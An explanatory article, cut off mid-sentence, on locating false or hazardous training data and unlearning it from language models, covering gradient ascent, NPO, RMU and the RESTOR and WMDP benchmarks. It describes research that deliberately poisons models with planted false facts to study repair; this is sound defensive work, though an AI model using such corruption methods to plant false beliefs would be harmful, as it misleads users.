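# Locating harmful or false training data before unlearning it

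## What does it mean to locate harmful data before unlearning it?

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as though certain data had never been part of its training. Much of the work on it grew out of privacy law, where a person asks a company to delete their records and the developer knows exactly which records' influence to remove from the model. With false or dangerous text, the developer has no such list. Before unlearning can start, someone has to do localisation, which means finding the documents, passages or words in the training corpus that caused the model's unwanted behaviour.

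Suppose a corpus contains a great deal of correct text but also some passages that give Nelson Mandela's birthplace as the United States. A language model, which learns to predict the next word of a text, can pick up the false birthplace from these passages and repeat it to anyone who asks. *RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2024) created this situation deliberately by training an existing model on 3,000 passages that GPT-4 wrote around altered facts about famous people, with each false fact appearing about sixty times. The researchers knew where every false passage was because they had requested it, but the developer of an ordinary model, trained on text from all over the web, doesn't know where the false passages are.

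Repair takes four steps. Someone notices the unwanted behaviour, here the wrong birthplace. Someone locates its source in the corpus. An unlearning method then alters the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusted, so as to undo the effect of that source. Last comes a comparison with a clean model, meaning the model as it would be had it never met the false passages. (The model that did meet them is the corrupted model.)

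How much locating remains depends on how the developer discovered the problem. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) describes developers who discover bad data directly, by monitoring their data pipeline, running defences against tampering or receiving a tip-off. These developers have already identified some of the bad data. A developer who has only seen a wrong answer must trace it back to the training text, a case the paper does not study. Influence functions, which estimate how a model would change without one of its training examples, are one tool for doing this.

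Methods that edit facts need the correct facts to begin with, as Rezaei and colleagues point out. A developer could easily skip the search and train the model on Mandela's correct birthplace, but a developer who knows only that a source is unreliable doesn't have a correction for every statement in it.

### What gets located, and how well

Localisation can pick out whole documents, passages or tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of questions that test for hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, used both documents and passages. For the biology data to be unlearned, it collected whole scientific papers. For cybersecurity, it crawled the code-hosting site GitHub for documents and kept only the most relevant passages. It selected all this text by topic, not by tracing a model's answers back to their sources. Sometimes only a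 few tokens are false. In the sentence "Nelson Mandela was born in the United States in 1918", the year is right and only "United States" is wrong. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) handles such cases by marking single positions in a text for forgetting, such as the answer in a question-and-answer pair.

The data found in the search becomes the forget set, which is what the model should no longer reflect after unlearning. The unlearning method usually also receives a retain set, which helps preserve the model's other abilities. The retain set is rarely the whole remaining corpus. Rezaei and colleagues used a sample of ordinary web text. *The WMDP Benchmark* uses Wikipedia articles because a retain set too close in subject to the forget set worked less well. The model could relearn from it what it was supposed to lose.

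Two numbers describe how good a localisation is. Let *H* be the truly harmful data and *F* the data that someone has flagged as harmful. Then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{|F\cap H|}{|F|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|F\cap H|}{|H|}.$$

If a corpus contains 1,000 false passages, and a search flags 800 passages of which 600 are false, precision is 75% and recall is 60%. The forget set then includes 200 harmless passages and misses 400 false ones. Goel and colleagues use α for recall, the fraction of the manipulated data that a developer has identified. They assume that everything flagged is bad, so precision is always 100%.

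Precision depends on whether it is measured over documents or over statements. If every flagged document contains false statements, but half of its statements are true, precision is 100% by document and 50% by statement, and the unlearning method receives all of the statements. A targeted forget set containing only the false parts would fix this, but it requires a much finer-grained search.

### How the unlearning methods work

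Most methods have the same outer form. As *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) sets it out, the aim is to find parameters θ that minimise

$$L_F(\theta)+\lambda\,L_R(\theta).$$

The forget loss $L_F$ falls as the model loses what it learned from the forget set. The retain loss $L_R$ rises as the model performs worse on the retain set, and λ sets the weight of this loss. Methods differ mainly in the forget loss they use.

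Gradient ascent (GA) is the oldest idea and the simplest. Ordinary training lowers the model's prediction loss, which is −log of the probability that the model gives to the actual text. GA raises that loss on the forget set, in the hope of running the training backwards. Written as something to minimise, with $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability of text *y* after context *x* and the average taken over the forget set,

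$$L_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

This quantity has no lower bound. As the probability approaches zero, its logarithm goes to minus infinity, so training can always reduce it further. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show that in a simple classifier, the gradient for the weights behind the unwanted answer is (1 − *p*) times the input, where *p* is the probability of that answer. The gradient is small while the answer is well memorised, grows as the answer becomes less likely, and stays near full size once the answer has almost vanished. The method therefore makes its largest updates on text the model has already forgotten, and the model moves away from its starting point at a steady rate.

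Zhang and colleagues call the outcome catastrophic collapse. They observed it on *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark in which a model learns the biographies of 200 invented authors and then must unlearn some of them. In the smallest task, which was to forget 1% of the authors, the model trained with GA came closest to the desired model at the sixth gradient step and then deteriorated drastically. Its later outputs were often gibberish. One can stop early, but Zhang and colleagues found no discernible pattern in the best time to stop.

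The KL method is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The version that Rezaei and colleagues tested maximises, for each token in the forget set, the divergence between the predictions of the model under repair and those of the corrupted model. This objective doesn't specify what the model should predict instead, so a nonsensical prediction counts as progress as long as it differs from the old one. Zhang and colleagues saw this divergence explode under GA and level off at a moderate value under their own method, and concluded that it may not be suitable to maximise. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) still maximises a divergence of this kind, together with GA and a retain loss, while changing only selected layers of the model. The KL method is easily confused with "KL minimization" in *TOFU*, which means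 GA on the forget set plus a penalty for moving away from the original predictions on the *retain* set.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is Zhang and colleagues' answer to the collapse. It adapts a technique for training models on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. NPO drops the preferred answer and treats each piece of forget-set text as a rejected one. With $p_c$ for the probabilities of the corrupted model, the loss is

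$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_c(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

The fraction compares how likely the text is now with how likely it was before unlearning began, and β is a positive constant. The loss cannot fall below zero. More to the point, its gradient is the GA gradient multiplied, for each piece of text, by a weight

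$$W=\frac{2\,p_\theta^{\,\beta}}{p_\theta^{\,\beta}+p_c^{\,\beta}}.$$

At the start the two probabilities are equal, *W* is 1, and NPO pushes exactly as hard as GA. With β = 1, *W* falls to about 0.18 when the text has become ten times less likely than it was, and to about 0.02 when it has become a hundred times less likely. *W* is computed separately for each example, so text the model has not yet unlearned is still pushed at full strength. With a smaller β the push weakens more slowly, and as β approaches zero NPO turns back into GA. Zhang and colleagues prove, for the simple case of logistic regression, that the distance from the starting model grows linearly with the number of steps under GA but only logarithmically under NPO. No such proof covers a large language model, though their experiments on TOFU suggest the same result.

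Representation misdirection (RMU) works on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next, rather than on its output probabilities. At a chosen layer, it pushes the activation $h$ of every forget-set token towards one fixed random vector by minimising the average of $\|h-c\,u\|^2$, where $u$ is a random direction and $c$ is a scale. On the retain set, it keeps activations close to those of the original model. The method comes from *The WMDP Benchmark*, where an early version chose its direction more carefully. It took the difference between the activations for "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a hazardous subject, and moved the model in the novice direction. The version now in general use has a random direction instead.

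Sending everything to one point is crude and can damage knowledge the model should keep, as Shkabrii and colleagues show. They trained a small model on the occupations and university majors of 1,024 fictitious people, then had it unlearn the occupations of 256 of them. RMU brought accuracy on those occupations close to chance, but it also cut accuracy on the same people's majors from 99% to 19%, even though the majors were in the retain set. Their own method, which only removes the statistical link between activations and the next word, kept accuracy on the majors at 97%. New methods, including theirs, are still usually compared with GA, NPO and RMU.

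### The clean model as yardstick

The surest way to get a model that was never trained on the harmful data is to delete that data and retrain from scratch. Zhang and colleagues define the retrained model as the best possible result, and most of the field measures unlearning by how close the unlearned model comes to the retrained one. Goel and colleagues add that retraining gives a clean model only if the developer has found all of the harmful data, a condition the privacy literature could take for granted. If the search misses some of it, the new model is trained on that data too.

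For a large pretrained model, a retrained version is rarely available for comparison. Retraining means processing the whole corpus again, however little was removed, and *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) calls it infeasible at current training costs. Unlearning processes only the forget set and some retain data. Shkabrii and colleagues tried about 2,400 unlearning settings on models of up to seven billion parameters. This took roughly 2,000 processor-hours on high-end hardware, or less than an hour per setting on average.

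Experimenters work around the missing clean model in several ways, each with drawbacks. TOFU teaches the model about invented authors in a short extra round of training, which takes little compute to repeat without some of them. Rezaei and colleagues instead treat Llama-3 8B, an openly available model, as clean and corrupt a copy with false facts. This avoids retraining, but the copy learns the false facts all at once at the end of training, and they sit in the same small set of added parameters that unlearning is allowed to change. False text scattered through a pretraining corpus could well be harder to undo. Tests of hazardous knowledge often replace the clean model with a target score of 25% on four-option questions, the score expected from guessing. A model that had never read a dangerous paper might still score higher by using general biology, so the target only approximates a clean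 model's score.

### Forgetting the false answer and recovering the true one

After unlearning, a model that used to give the United States as Mandela's birthplace may give South Africa or Brazil instead. Either answer shows that the model has forgotten the false fact, but only South Africa shows that it has recovered the correct one. To distinguish forgetting from recovery, Rezaei and colleagues looked at questions that the clean model answered correctly and the corrupted model got wrong, in a setting where the false facts were mixed with unrelated true ones.

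| Method | True answer returns | New wrong answer | Planted answer stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 73.4% | 20.2% | 6.4% |
| KL method | 39.2% | 49.7% | 11.1% |
| GA | 21.3% | 66.3% | 12.4% |

A test that checked only whether the planted answer had disappeared would score the three methods similarly, at 94%, 89% and 88%, but they differ widely in how often the true answer returns. Rezaei and colleagues also found that GA lowered the probability of the planted answer and spread it over other plausible answers, whereas NPO mostly returned it to the answer that the clean model would have produced.

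It is a little surprising that the true answer can come back, since no method was given a document that contained it. Rezaei and colleagues infer that the corruption had hidden the earlier knowledge without destroying it. Unlearning can therefore recover only what the model knew before, which fits another of their findings, that recovery was more likely for the kinds of fact the clean model had been good at, such as a person's citizenship, than for those it had been less reliable on, such as a cause of death.

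For whole models it is convenient to express recovery as the share of lost accuracy that unlearning brings back,

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{A_{\text{unlearned}}-A_{\text{corrupted}}}{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

where *A* is accuracy on the affected questions. A value of 1 means full repair, and a value below 0 means that unlearning made matters worse. The clean model is itself no oracle. Llama-3 8B answered about 66% of the questions correctly before anyone corrupted it, and full recovery means getting back to 66%.

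The measure makes sense for falsehoods. Removing hazardous knowledge doesn't reveal a better answer, so the goal is to remove it and leave the rest of the model intact. Goel and colleagues draw a related contrast between removing someone's accurate records for privacy, which tends to make a model slightly worse, and removing manipulated data, which should make it better on the affected topics.

### Data and weights

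Much of the unlearning literature uses "localisation" for a different search, which looks for where a piece of knowledge is stored in the model's weights (its parameters). In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) found that unlearning holds up better against rephrased questions and further training when it changes only the layers used to look up a fact. Boglioni and colleagues planted synthetic personal data in weights they chose, and found that the best existing method they tested hit those weights barely more often than chance (0.515 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Neither search replaces the other. Even when Boglioni and colleagues gave a method the exact location of the weights, it still needed a forget set.

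## If the false passages were known exactly, would unlearning only them work better?

Finding the false sentences in a corpus takes more work than finding the documents that contain them, and the extra work is worthwhile only if unlearning the sentences alone gives a better model. Rezaei and colleagues tested this in their RESTOR benchmark. They already knew every false statement, so they could give an unlearning method either whole corrupted passages or the false statements alone, and compare the repaired models.

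### The experiment

The benchmark starts from 1,051 facts about 50 people in the open database Wikidata, among them Ronaldinho, Isla Fisher and Heinrich Himmler. Each of the 3,000 corrupting passages contains five false facts about one person and 5*k* true facts about unrelated things, such as countries, companies and football clubs, where *k* is the number of true facts per false fact. At *k* = 0, a passage has only false facts and is about 46 tokens long. At *k* = 5, it also has 25 true facts and is about 326 tokens long. A sample passage with *k* = 2 includes the false claims that Aaron Burr, an early American politician, studied at Stanford and plays for the Miami Heat, along with the true facts that Indonesia belongs to the United Nations and China borders Mongolia.

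The researchers tested a model by showing it five questions with their answers, all about the same kind of fact, such as other people's occupations. They then asked it for that fact about one of the 50 people. The model answered three times, and GPT-3.5 judged whether most of the answers were close enough to the truth. The researchers checked 100 of these judgements by hand and agreed with 94.

The clean model, Llama-3 8B, got 65.84% of the questions right. Training on the *k* = 0 passages lowered this only to 61.46%. Adding true text to the passages lowered accuracy further, to 44.45% at *k* = 5. Rezaei and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the passages being longer and more varied. Oddly, the passages with the highest density of falsehood did the least harm. For each model corrupted with *k* = 1 to 5, the researchers ran each unlearning method twice, once on the full passages and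 once on a targeted forget set made up of the *k* = 0 passages, which state the same false facts and nothing else.

| *k* | Corrupted | KL, full | KL, targeted | GA, full | GA, targeted | NPO, full | NPO, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.71 | 45.16 | 61.46 | 42.17 | 49.71 | 64.92 | 62.10 |
| 2 | 49.35 | 41.80 | 59.23 | 32.73 | 42.95 | 62.80 | 62.45 |
| 3 | 50.36 | 47.52 | 60.77 | 34.85 | 46.11 | 63.95 | 61.60 |
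| 4 | 45.72 | 41.95 | 57.67 | 35.29 | 47.51 | 63.41 | 60.48 |
| 5 | 44.45 | 44.65 | 58.74 | 38.03 | 48.15 | 63.91 | 62.24 |

Averaged over the five rows, targeting raises accuracy by 15.4 points for the KL method, which pushes predictions away from the corrupted model's, and by 10.3 points for gradient ascent. It lowers accuracy by 2.0 points for NPO, whose updates shrink as the text becomes unlikely.

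The loss under NPO is close to the noise, because with about a thousand questions the standard error of a single accuracy is around 1.5 points. The loss appears in all five rows, but they all use the same targeted set, so they aren't five independent tests.

Unlearning only the false statements improves GA's results, but not enough to make the method useful. At *k* = 1, 2 and 3, the model is still less accurate after targeted GA than it was before any unlearning.

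Recovery, the share of the lost accuracy that unlearning brings back, makes the methods easier to compare. At *k* = 4 corruption cost the model 65.84 − 45.72 = 20.12 points. For the KL method with the targeted set,

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{57.67-45.72}{20.12}=\frac{11.95}{20.12}\approx 59\%,$$

whereas the same method on the full passages gives −19%. GA goes from −52% to 9%. NPO goes from 88% to 73%. Someone who had been using the KL method at *k* = 4 could have gained 16 points by targeting the forget set, or 21 points by switching to NPO and leaving the passages whole. On this model the choice of algorithm mattered more than the targeting, and it costs far less than a search for individual false sentences.

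### Why the surrounding text might matter

GA treats every token of a passage alike. For a passage of *T* tokens, the quantity it minimises splits into two sums,

$$\frac{1}{T}\Big[\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{false}}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i})+\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unrelated}}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big].$$

If five false facts take up about as many tokens in a long passage as they do alone, the first sum covers roughly 46 of the 326 tokens at *k* = 5. Most of the pressure then falls on sentences that didn't need unlearning, like the one about Indonesia. The KL method has the same problem because it also acts on every position, including those where the corruption changed nothing. A retain set of ordinary web text counteracts the damage, but Rezaei and colleagues deliberately excluded anything about the tested facts from it.

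NPO receives the unrelated text too, but because its push fades, it should stop pushing against the true sentences before it does much harm. That would explain why NPO tolerates the unrelated text, but not why it does slightly better with it, if that difference is real. Perhaps the full passages help because they are the text that corrupted the model, and pushing against them retraces the corruption more closely than pushing against a shorter restatement. These explanations are conjecture. Rezaei and colleagues attribute the contrast to the different loss functions and leave the specific causes to further work.

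Another of their experiments supports the idea that GA itself damages the model. They trained models on the *k* = 4 passages for 3, 5, 8 and 10 epochs (complete passes through the data), which left accuracies from 62.15% down to 50.22%. GA then lowered all four models to between 34% and 38%. The least corrupted model lost 26 points, though it had hardly needed repair. NPO left the four between 59% and 62%, and barely changed the least corrupted model.

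In the main passages, true and false statements alternate, sometimes within one sentence. Rezaei and colleagues also generated a second set of passages with other prompts, and the results on it fit the account less well. Unlearning these passages in full raised accuracy at every *k* from 1 to 4 with both GA and the KL method. At *k* = 4, the corrupted model scored 39.8%, and unlearning raised this to 53.3% with GA (a 52% recovery), 57.0% with the KL method (66%) and 62.1% with NPO (85%). The KL method recovered more from whole passages here than from the targeted set in the main experiment.

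So unrelated text alone doesn't ruin GA and KL. How true and false statements are blended also seems to matter, and the 15-point gain from targeting comes from one style of passage.

### Which answers came back

A single accuracy figure combines two opposite effects, because unlearning can restore right answers that the corruption had overwritten but can also destroy right answers that had survived. Rezaei and colleagues counted both after unlearning on the full passages. The first three columns below cover questions that only the clean model got right, and the last covers questions that both models got right. The ranges cover *k* = 2 to 5.

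| Method | Recovered | Forgotten but still wrong | Unchanged | Surviving answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 64–73% | 20–23% | 6–13% | 4–5% |
| KL method | 25–39% | 50–62% | 7–19% | 25–37% |
| GA | 18–21% | 66–72% | 10–13% | 31–50% |

The last column shows why recovery can be negative. At *k* = 4, GA restored 21% of the overwritten answers but destroyed 32% of the surviving ones, and more answers had survived than had been overwritten, so it destroyed more answers than it restored. The shares for the KL method are less precise than they appear. At *k* = 4, the NPO and GA figures fit a total of 282 questions, but no whole number out of 282 gives the 39.23% reported for KL, so that figure must come from a different set of questions.

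The link between recovery and the clean model's earlier accuracy holds only across types of question, so it doesn't show that the model's confidence in a particular fact predicts whether that fact returns. Part of the link could also come from guessing, because some types of question have few plausible answers. A model that has merely stopped giving planted answers has a fair chance of guessing a person's sex correctly, but a much smaller chance of guessing their employer.

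The damage also reached people whom the false passages never mentioned. In one test, Rezaei and colleagues planted false facts about only 25 of the 50 people. Accuracy on those 25 fell from 66.31% to 48.66%, and accuracy on the other 25 fell almost as far, from 64.97% to 50.32%. The researchers suggest that the model had learned something wrong about whole relations more than about particular people, such as how to answer questions about occupation. The size of the corpus supports this, because 3,000 passages with five false facts each, and about sixty appearances per fact, could contain only about 250 different false facts, far fewer than the 1,051 questions.

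This complicates any search that starts from a wrong answer. If a model gives the wrong occupation for Isla Fisher, the passages responsible may be about a dozen other people, and looking up every document that mentions her would find none of them. It may also help explain why true answers can return without anyone supplying them. If the corruption mostly taught the model a wrong way to answer a type of question, then removing that tendency would uncover many separate facts at once.

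### When the exact passages were not enough

Rezaei and colleagues also created a corruption that none of the methods could undo. They swapped names in 3,107 passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset built on Wikipedia articles. Quincy Jones replaced people called John or George, and the French oceanographer Jacques Cousteau replaced Beyoncé, among others. In one resulting passage, Cousteau releases an album, appears in *The Pink Panther* and wins a record-setting number of Grammys.

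Accuracy on facts about the five targeted people dropped from 67.28% to 30.86%. After unlearning, it was 32.41% with GA, 28.39% with the KL method and 31.17% with NPO. With questions about only five people, the differences between these figures mean little. The best result, from GA, recovered about 4% of the lost accuracy.

The forget set again contained every passage that had corrupted the model and no others, but unlearning it still wasn't enough. Rezaei and colleagues attribute this to the diversity of the passages. In the main experiment, about sixty passages repeat the same false birthplace, so unlearning has one well-defined association to weaken. The swapped passages spread their errors over thousands of unrelated claims, few of which directly contradict the tested facts. The Beyoncé passage doesn't mention where Cousteau was born, yet after training on many such passages the model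 no longer answers questions about him correctly. A more targeted forget set might contain only the swapped names, or only the sentences around them, but it is unknown whether that would have helped, because the researchers ran the three methods only on complete passages.

Misinformation from the web could resemble either case. A hoax that many sites copy is like the repeated birthplace. A source that constantly confuses two people with similar names is more like the swapped SQuAD passages, and even a perfect list of its pages might not help the methods tested here much.

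### How far the result carries

The abstract of RESTOR (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) states that "localizing unlearning targets can enhance unlearning performance", and the claim holds with the qualifier "can". But for their targeted set, Rezaei and colleagues used the *k* = 0 passages, which GPT-4 had written separately from the same false facts. They did not run a localisation tool or cut anything out of the corrupted passages.

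The targeted set had perfect precision and recall over the false statements by construction, so the gains show only what a flawless search could offer. The comparison also changed several things at once. Besides containing no unrelated facts, the targeted passages were up to seven times shorter, and the corrupted model had never trained on their exact wording. A fairer test would have deleted the true sentences from the full passages and left the false ones unchanged. Unlearning equally short extracts that still mixed true and false sentences would also have helped show how much of the gain comes from length alone.

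Unrelated text also lowered the passages' average perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, from 30 at *k* = 0 to about 16 at *k* = 5. Rezaei and colleagues note that this makes them harder to detect. The blended passages did the most damage, so a search would be most valuable for those that are hardest to find.

Rezaei and colleagues used the same low-rank adapter, a small set of added parameters, for both corruption and unlearning, which favours recovery. The original Llama-3 8B stayed frozen beneath it with its true facts intact, so switching the adapter off would have fully repaired the model. They chose this arrangement so that unlearning could in principle reach the clean state. It makes their finding that the true answers were hidden rather than destroyed much less surprising. When false text has changed a model's own weights during pretraining, there is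 no guarantee that an intact earlier version remains underneath.

The effect of RESTOR's late corruption is harder to judge. A falsehood repeated throughout pretraining might leave no earlier true belief to restore, but late data may be harder to remove. *Revisiting the Past* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Yu and colleagues that unlearning is hardest when the unwanted data arrives late. RESTOR's results could therefore overstate or understate how well unlearning works, depending on whether the model ever learned the truth.

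### Other models

The clearest reason for caution about the ranking of the methods is in an appendix to RESTOR, where Rezaei and colleagues repeated the *k* = 4 comparison with Mistral 7B, another openly available model. Corruption lowered that model's accuracy from 51.95% to 35.03%.

| Method on Mistral 7B | Full passages | Targeted set | Recovery, full | Recovery, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
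| KL method | 36.04 | 44.92 | 6% | 58% |
| GA | 22.96 | 28.58 | −71% | −38% |
| NPO | 42.47 | 43.55 | 44% | 50% |

On Mistral 7B, targeting again helped the KL method and GA. With the full passages, NPO recovered only half as much as it had on Llama-3 8B, and targeting helped it slightly instead of hurting it. The KL method with the targeted set gave the best of the six results. Compared with KL on full passages, targeting raised the result by 9 points, while switching to NPO raised it by only 6. The algorithm therefore mattered more than the targeting on Llama-3 8B, but not on Mistral 7B.

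NPO did worse still in a later rerun by the same lead author. *Revisiting the Past* trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the RESTOR passages, which lowered its accuracy from 64.80% to 44.31%. NPO raised it only to 48.45%, recovering 20% of the loss. On OLMo-2-7B, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions, corruption lowered accuracy from 49.76% to 37.60%, and NPO lowered it further, to 34.73%. Limited tuning may partly explain these results, since the researchers tried only one learning rate for NPO on RESTOR and picked the best of five epochs. Still, NPO recovered 88% in one study and did harm in another, so its results are weak evidence that targeting isn't needed.

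The method that did work in the rerun, model state arithmetic, uses the model's history. It starts from a checkpoint with parameters $\theta_0$, saved before the model met the false passages, and trains that checkpoint on them to get $\theta_1$. The difference between the two estimates what the passages do to a model. Subtracting a multiple of it from the corrupted model's parameters $\theta_c$ gives the repaired model,

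$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}}=\theta_c-\alpha(\theta_1-\theta_0).$$

This recovered 96% of the lost accuracy on Llama when the checkpoint came immediately before the corruption. On OLMo it recovered 84% from the last checkpoint and 66% from one about 3.5 trillion training tokens older. RESTOR had tried the same subtraction starting from the corrupted model, but it failed because a model that had already overfitted the passages learned little from seeing them again. The method still requires a forget set. It also requires a record of when the bad data first entered training, since checkpoints from after that point worked less well in tests on TOFU's invented authors. A localisation method would therefore be more useful if it also returned when each document entered training.

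Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, give a different reason to be careful with NPO. They taught nine models, each with at most about two billion parameters, a few invented facts to be forgotten later and others to be kept. They then trained a reference model on the same data without the facts to be forgotten. RESTOR has no such retrained model to compare against. At matched levels of forgetting, the predictions of models repaired with GA or NPO were about twice as far from the reference model's as those of models repaired by methods that steer them back towards an earlier state. A search over 32 settings didn't close the gap. Between 77% and 87% of the models produced by loss-based methods, including NPO, also still showed traces of the facts when tested on rephrased versions of them.

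These findings don't directly contradict RESTOR. An invented fact has no true answer to recover, so the study can't show whether a true answer would have returned. RESTOR's questions are also worded quite differently from its passages, so a method that only suppressed the passages' wording would not have scored well on them. Yang and Yeung do show that a repaired model can pass a test of its answers while differing considerably from a model that never saw the data.

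No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison between full and targeted forget sets. OLMo-2-7B would be the most informative model to try it on. On Llama-3 8B, NPO recovered so much from whole passages that a better forget set could add little. On OLMo, NPO did harm. GA and the KL method also mostly did harm in the original experiment, and those were the two methods that targeting helped.

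## Does it help to unlearn single words instead of whole passages?

Most words in a sentence that states an unwanted fact are unrelated to that fact. For example, in TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, an answer about Carmen Montenegro's parents that the model must unlearn includes the words "her mother worked as a Waiter/Waitress, while her father was an Optometrist". Only "Waiter/Waitress" and "Optometrist" give the unwanted information. Words such as "her", "worked as a" and "while" make the sentence grammatical, and the model needs them to write other text.

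Several recent methods are designed to unlearn the words for professions without unlearning the grammar. They all start from a forget set that someone has already chosen and search it for the words to unlearn.

### The token-weighted loss

These methods give each token of the forget set a weight *z*, usually between 0 and 1, and minimise

$$L(\theta,z)=\sum_{x\in D_R}\sum_t \ell_R(x_t\mid x_{<t};\theta)+\sum_{x\in D_F}\sum_t z_{x,t}\,\ell_F(x_t\mid x_{<t};\theta).$$

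Here $x_t$ is a token, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $\ell_R$ and $\ell_F$ are the retain and forget losses for a single token. For GA, $\ell_F$ is the token's log-probability. Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary unlearning. A token with weight 0 stays in the text as context for predicting later tokens, but unlearning doesn't push its own probability down. RESTOR's targeted forget set, by contrast, left out the unrelated sentences.

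The ideal weights for the Montenegro sentence are 1 on the two professions and 0 everywhere else. Developers rarely have such labels, so the methods estimate the weights, each in a different way.

### Ways of setting the weights

One approach looks for words that a model could not have predicted without the forget set. Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, train two assistant models, for example one on all the data and one on the retain set alone. Their method, Selective Unlearning, selects a token when the two assistants' probabilities for it differ by more than a threshold. Both assistants should give "worked as a" about the same probability, but the one trained on the forget set should give "Optometrist" a much higher probability. The method then applies GA to a window of five tokens around each selected token, to cover the whole phrase, and trains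 normally on the retain set.

The fair comparison for token selection is with GA and the same retain training on all tokens. On TOFU, with 10% of the authors to forget, both versions almost eliminated the overlap between the model's answers and the unwanted ones. The truth ratio on retained authors, which measures whether the model prefers correct answers to wrong ones, was 0.46 before unlearning, 0.39 after unlearning without selection, and 0.48 with it. On real-world facts, however, the ratio was lower with selection (0.57) than without it (0.73). On MUSE-News, a benchmark of BBC articles, the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.55 before unlearning to 0.17 without selection and 0.19 with it, so most of the damage remained.

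Training a language model on the retain set alone is also nearly the same as the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid. Wan and colleagues got similar results with n-gram models, which only count short sequences of words and take very little compute to train.

Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, need no assistants. They use the entropy of the model's own prediction,

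$$H_i=-\sum_v p(v\mid x_{<i})\log p(v\mid x_{<i}),$$

where the sum runs over every token *v* that could come next. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. After "her mother worked", there is little doubt about "as", but many professions could follow "worked as a". In an answer of *n* tokens, each token gets the weight $nH_i/\sum_j H_j$. The weights average 1, so some exceed 1, and the total weight is the same as in ordinary GA.

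Koh and colleagues tested this on the 10% task with three Llama models. In the table, "distance" is −log₁₀ of the p-value from a test comparing the unlearned model's outputs with those of a model retrained without the forget set. Below 1.3, the difference isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. "Utility lost" is the relative drop in TOFU's score for retained and general knowledge.

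| Model | GA: distance | GA: utility lost | Entropy-weighted GA: distance | Entropy-weighted GA: utility lost | NPO: distance | NPO: utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.64 | 4.3% | 0.49 | 3.5% | 1.03 | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.74 | 4.4% | 0.33 | 3.7% | 1.11 | 4.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.17 | 1.3% | 2.00 | 1.8% | 0.33 | 6.3% |

Entropy weights brought GA much closer to the retrained model in all three cases, but weighted GA still failed the test on the largest model. NPO passed the test on that model without any selection, though it lost more utility.

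The gains were smaller on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge. Koh and colleagues used StableLM Zephyr 3B and chose settings at which every method scored about 35% on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, down from 45% before unlearning. Entropy weights lowered accuracy on the biology questions to 36.5%, compared with 39.8% for plain GA, but made no difference on cybersecurity. Selecting named entities with an off-the-shelf language parser did equally well on biology and slightly better on cybersecurity. Hazardous knowledge is often a procedure spread over many sentences, which may be why picking out informative words helps less here than with an author's biography.

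Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, describe their method as comparing the model's predictions with and without access to the forget set. In practice, on TOFU, they mask every noun in the question and measure how far the log-probability of each answer token shifts. They combine this shift with entropy, weighted 70 to 30, and unlearn only the top-scoring 20% of tokens in each text. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B on the 10% task as extraction strengths, which measure how much of an answer the model can still complete word for word.

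| Method | Forget set, all tokens | Forget set, selected | Retain set, all tokens | Retain set, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.163 | 0.072 | 0.418 | 0.630 |
| NPO | 0.214 | 0.082 | 0.471 | 0.658 |
| RMU | 0.172 | 0.071 | 0.297 | 0.434 |

Before unlearning, the model scored 0.812 on the forget set and 0.836 on the retain set, so selection improved both forgetting and retention by a wide margin. TOFU's broader utility score rose less, from 0.51 to 0.57 with GA and from 0.60 to 0.61 with NPO. On WMDP, the same selection lowered NPO's biology accuracy from 34.7% to 32.8% and raised MMLU from 54.8% to 56.9%. A softer version, which gives every token some weight, was less reliable and reduced NPO's utility on TOFU from 0.60 to 0.55.

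Dropping four fifths of the tokens also shrinks the total forget loss relative to the retain loss, which could explain some of the better retention but wouldn't easily explain why forgetting improved too. Unlearning a random fifth of the tokens would be the natural control.

Masking the question is a rough substitute for a model that never saw the forget set. In the Montenegro example, the answer begins with the author's name, which stays unmasked, so a model that has memorised the sentence may still predict "Optometrist" without the question. The name, which only repeats the question, would probably show the larger shift.

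The method in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Qiang and colleagues, 2026), as Wu and Zhou describe it, labels the words of a forget set as "unwanted" or "general" and applies a preference-based loss only to the unwanted ones. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) object in *Learning What to Forget* that having a language model label every text may be costly at scale and raises privacy concerns when the text is sensitive.

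Their own method learns the weights from conflict with the retain set. For a single token *i*, they define the conflict as

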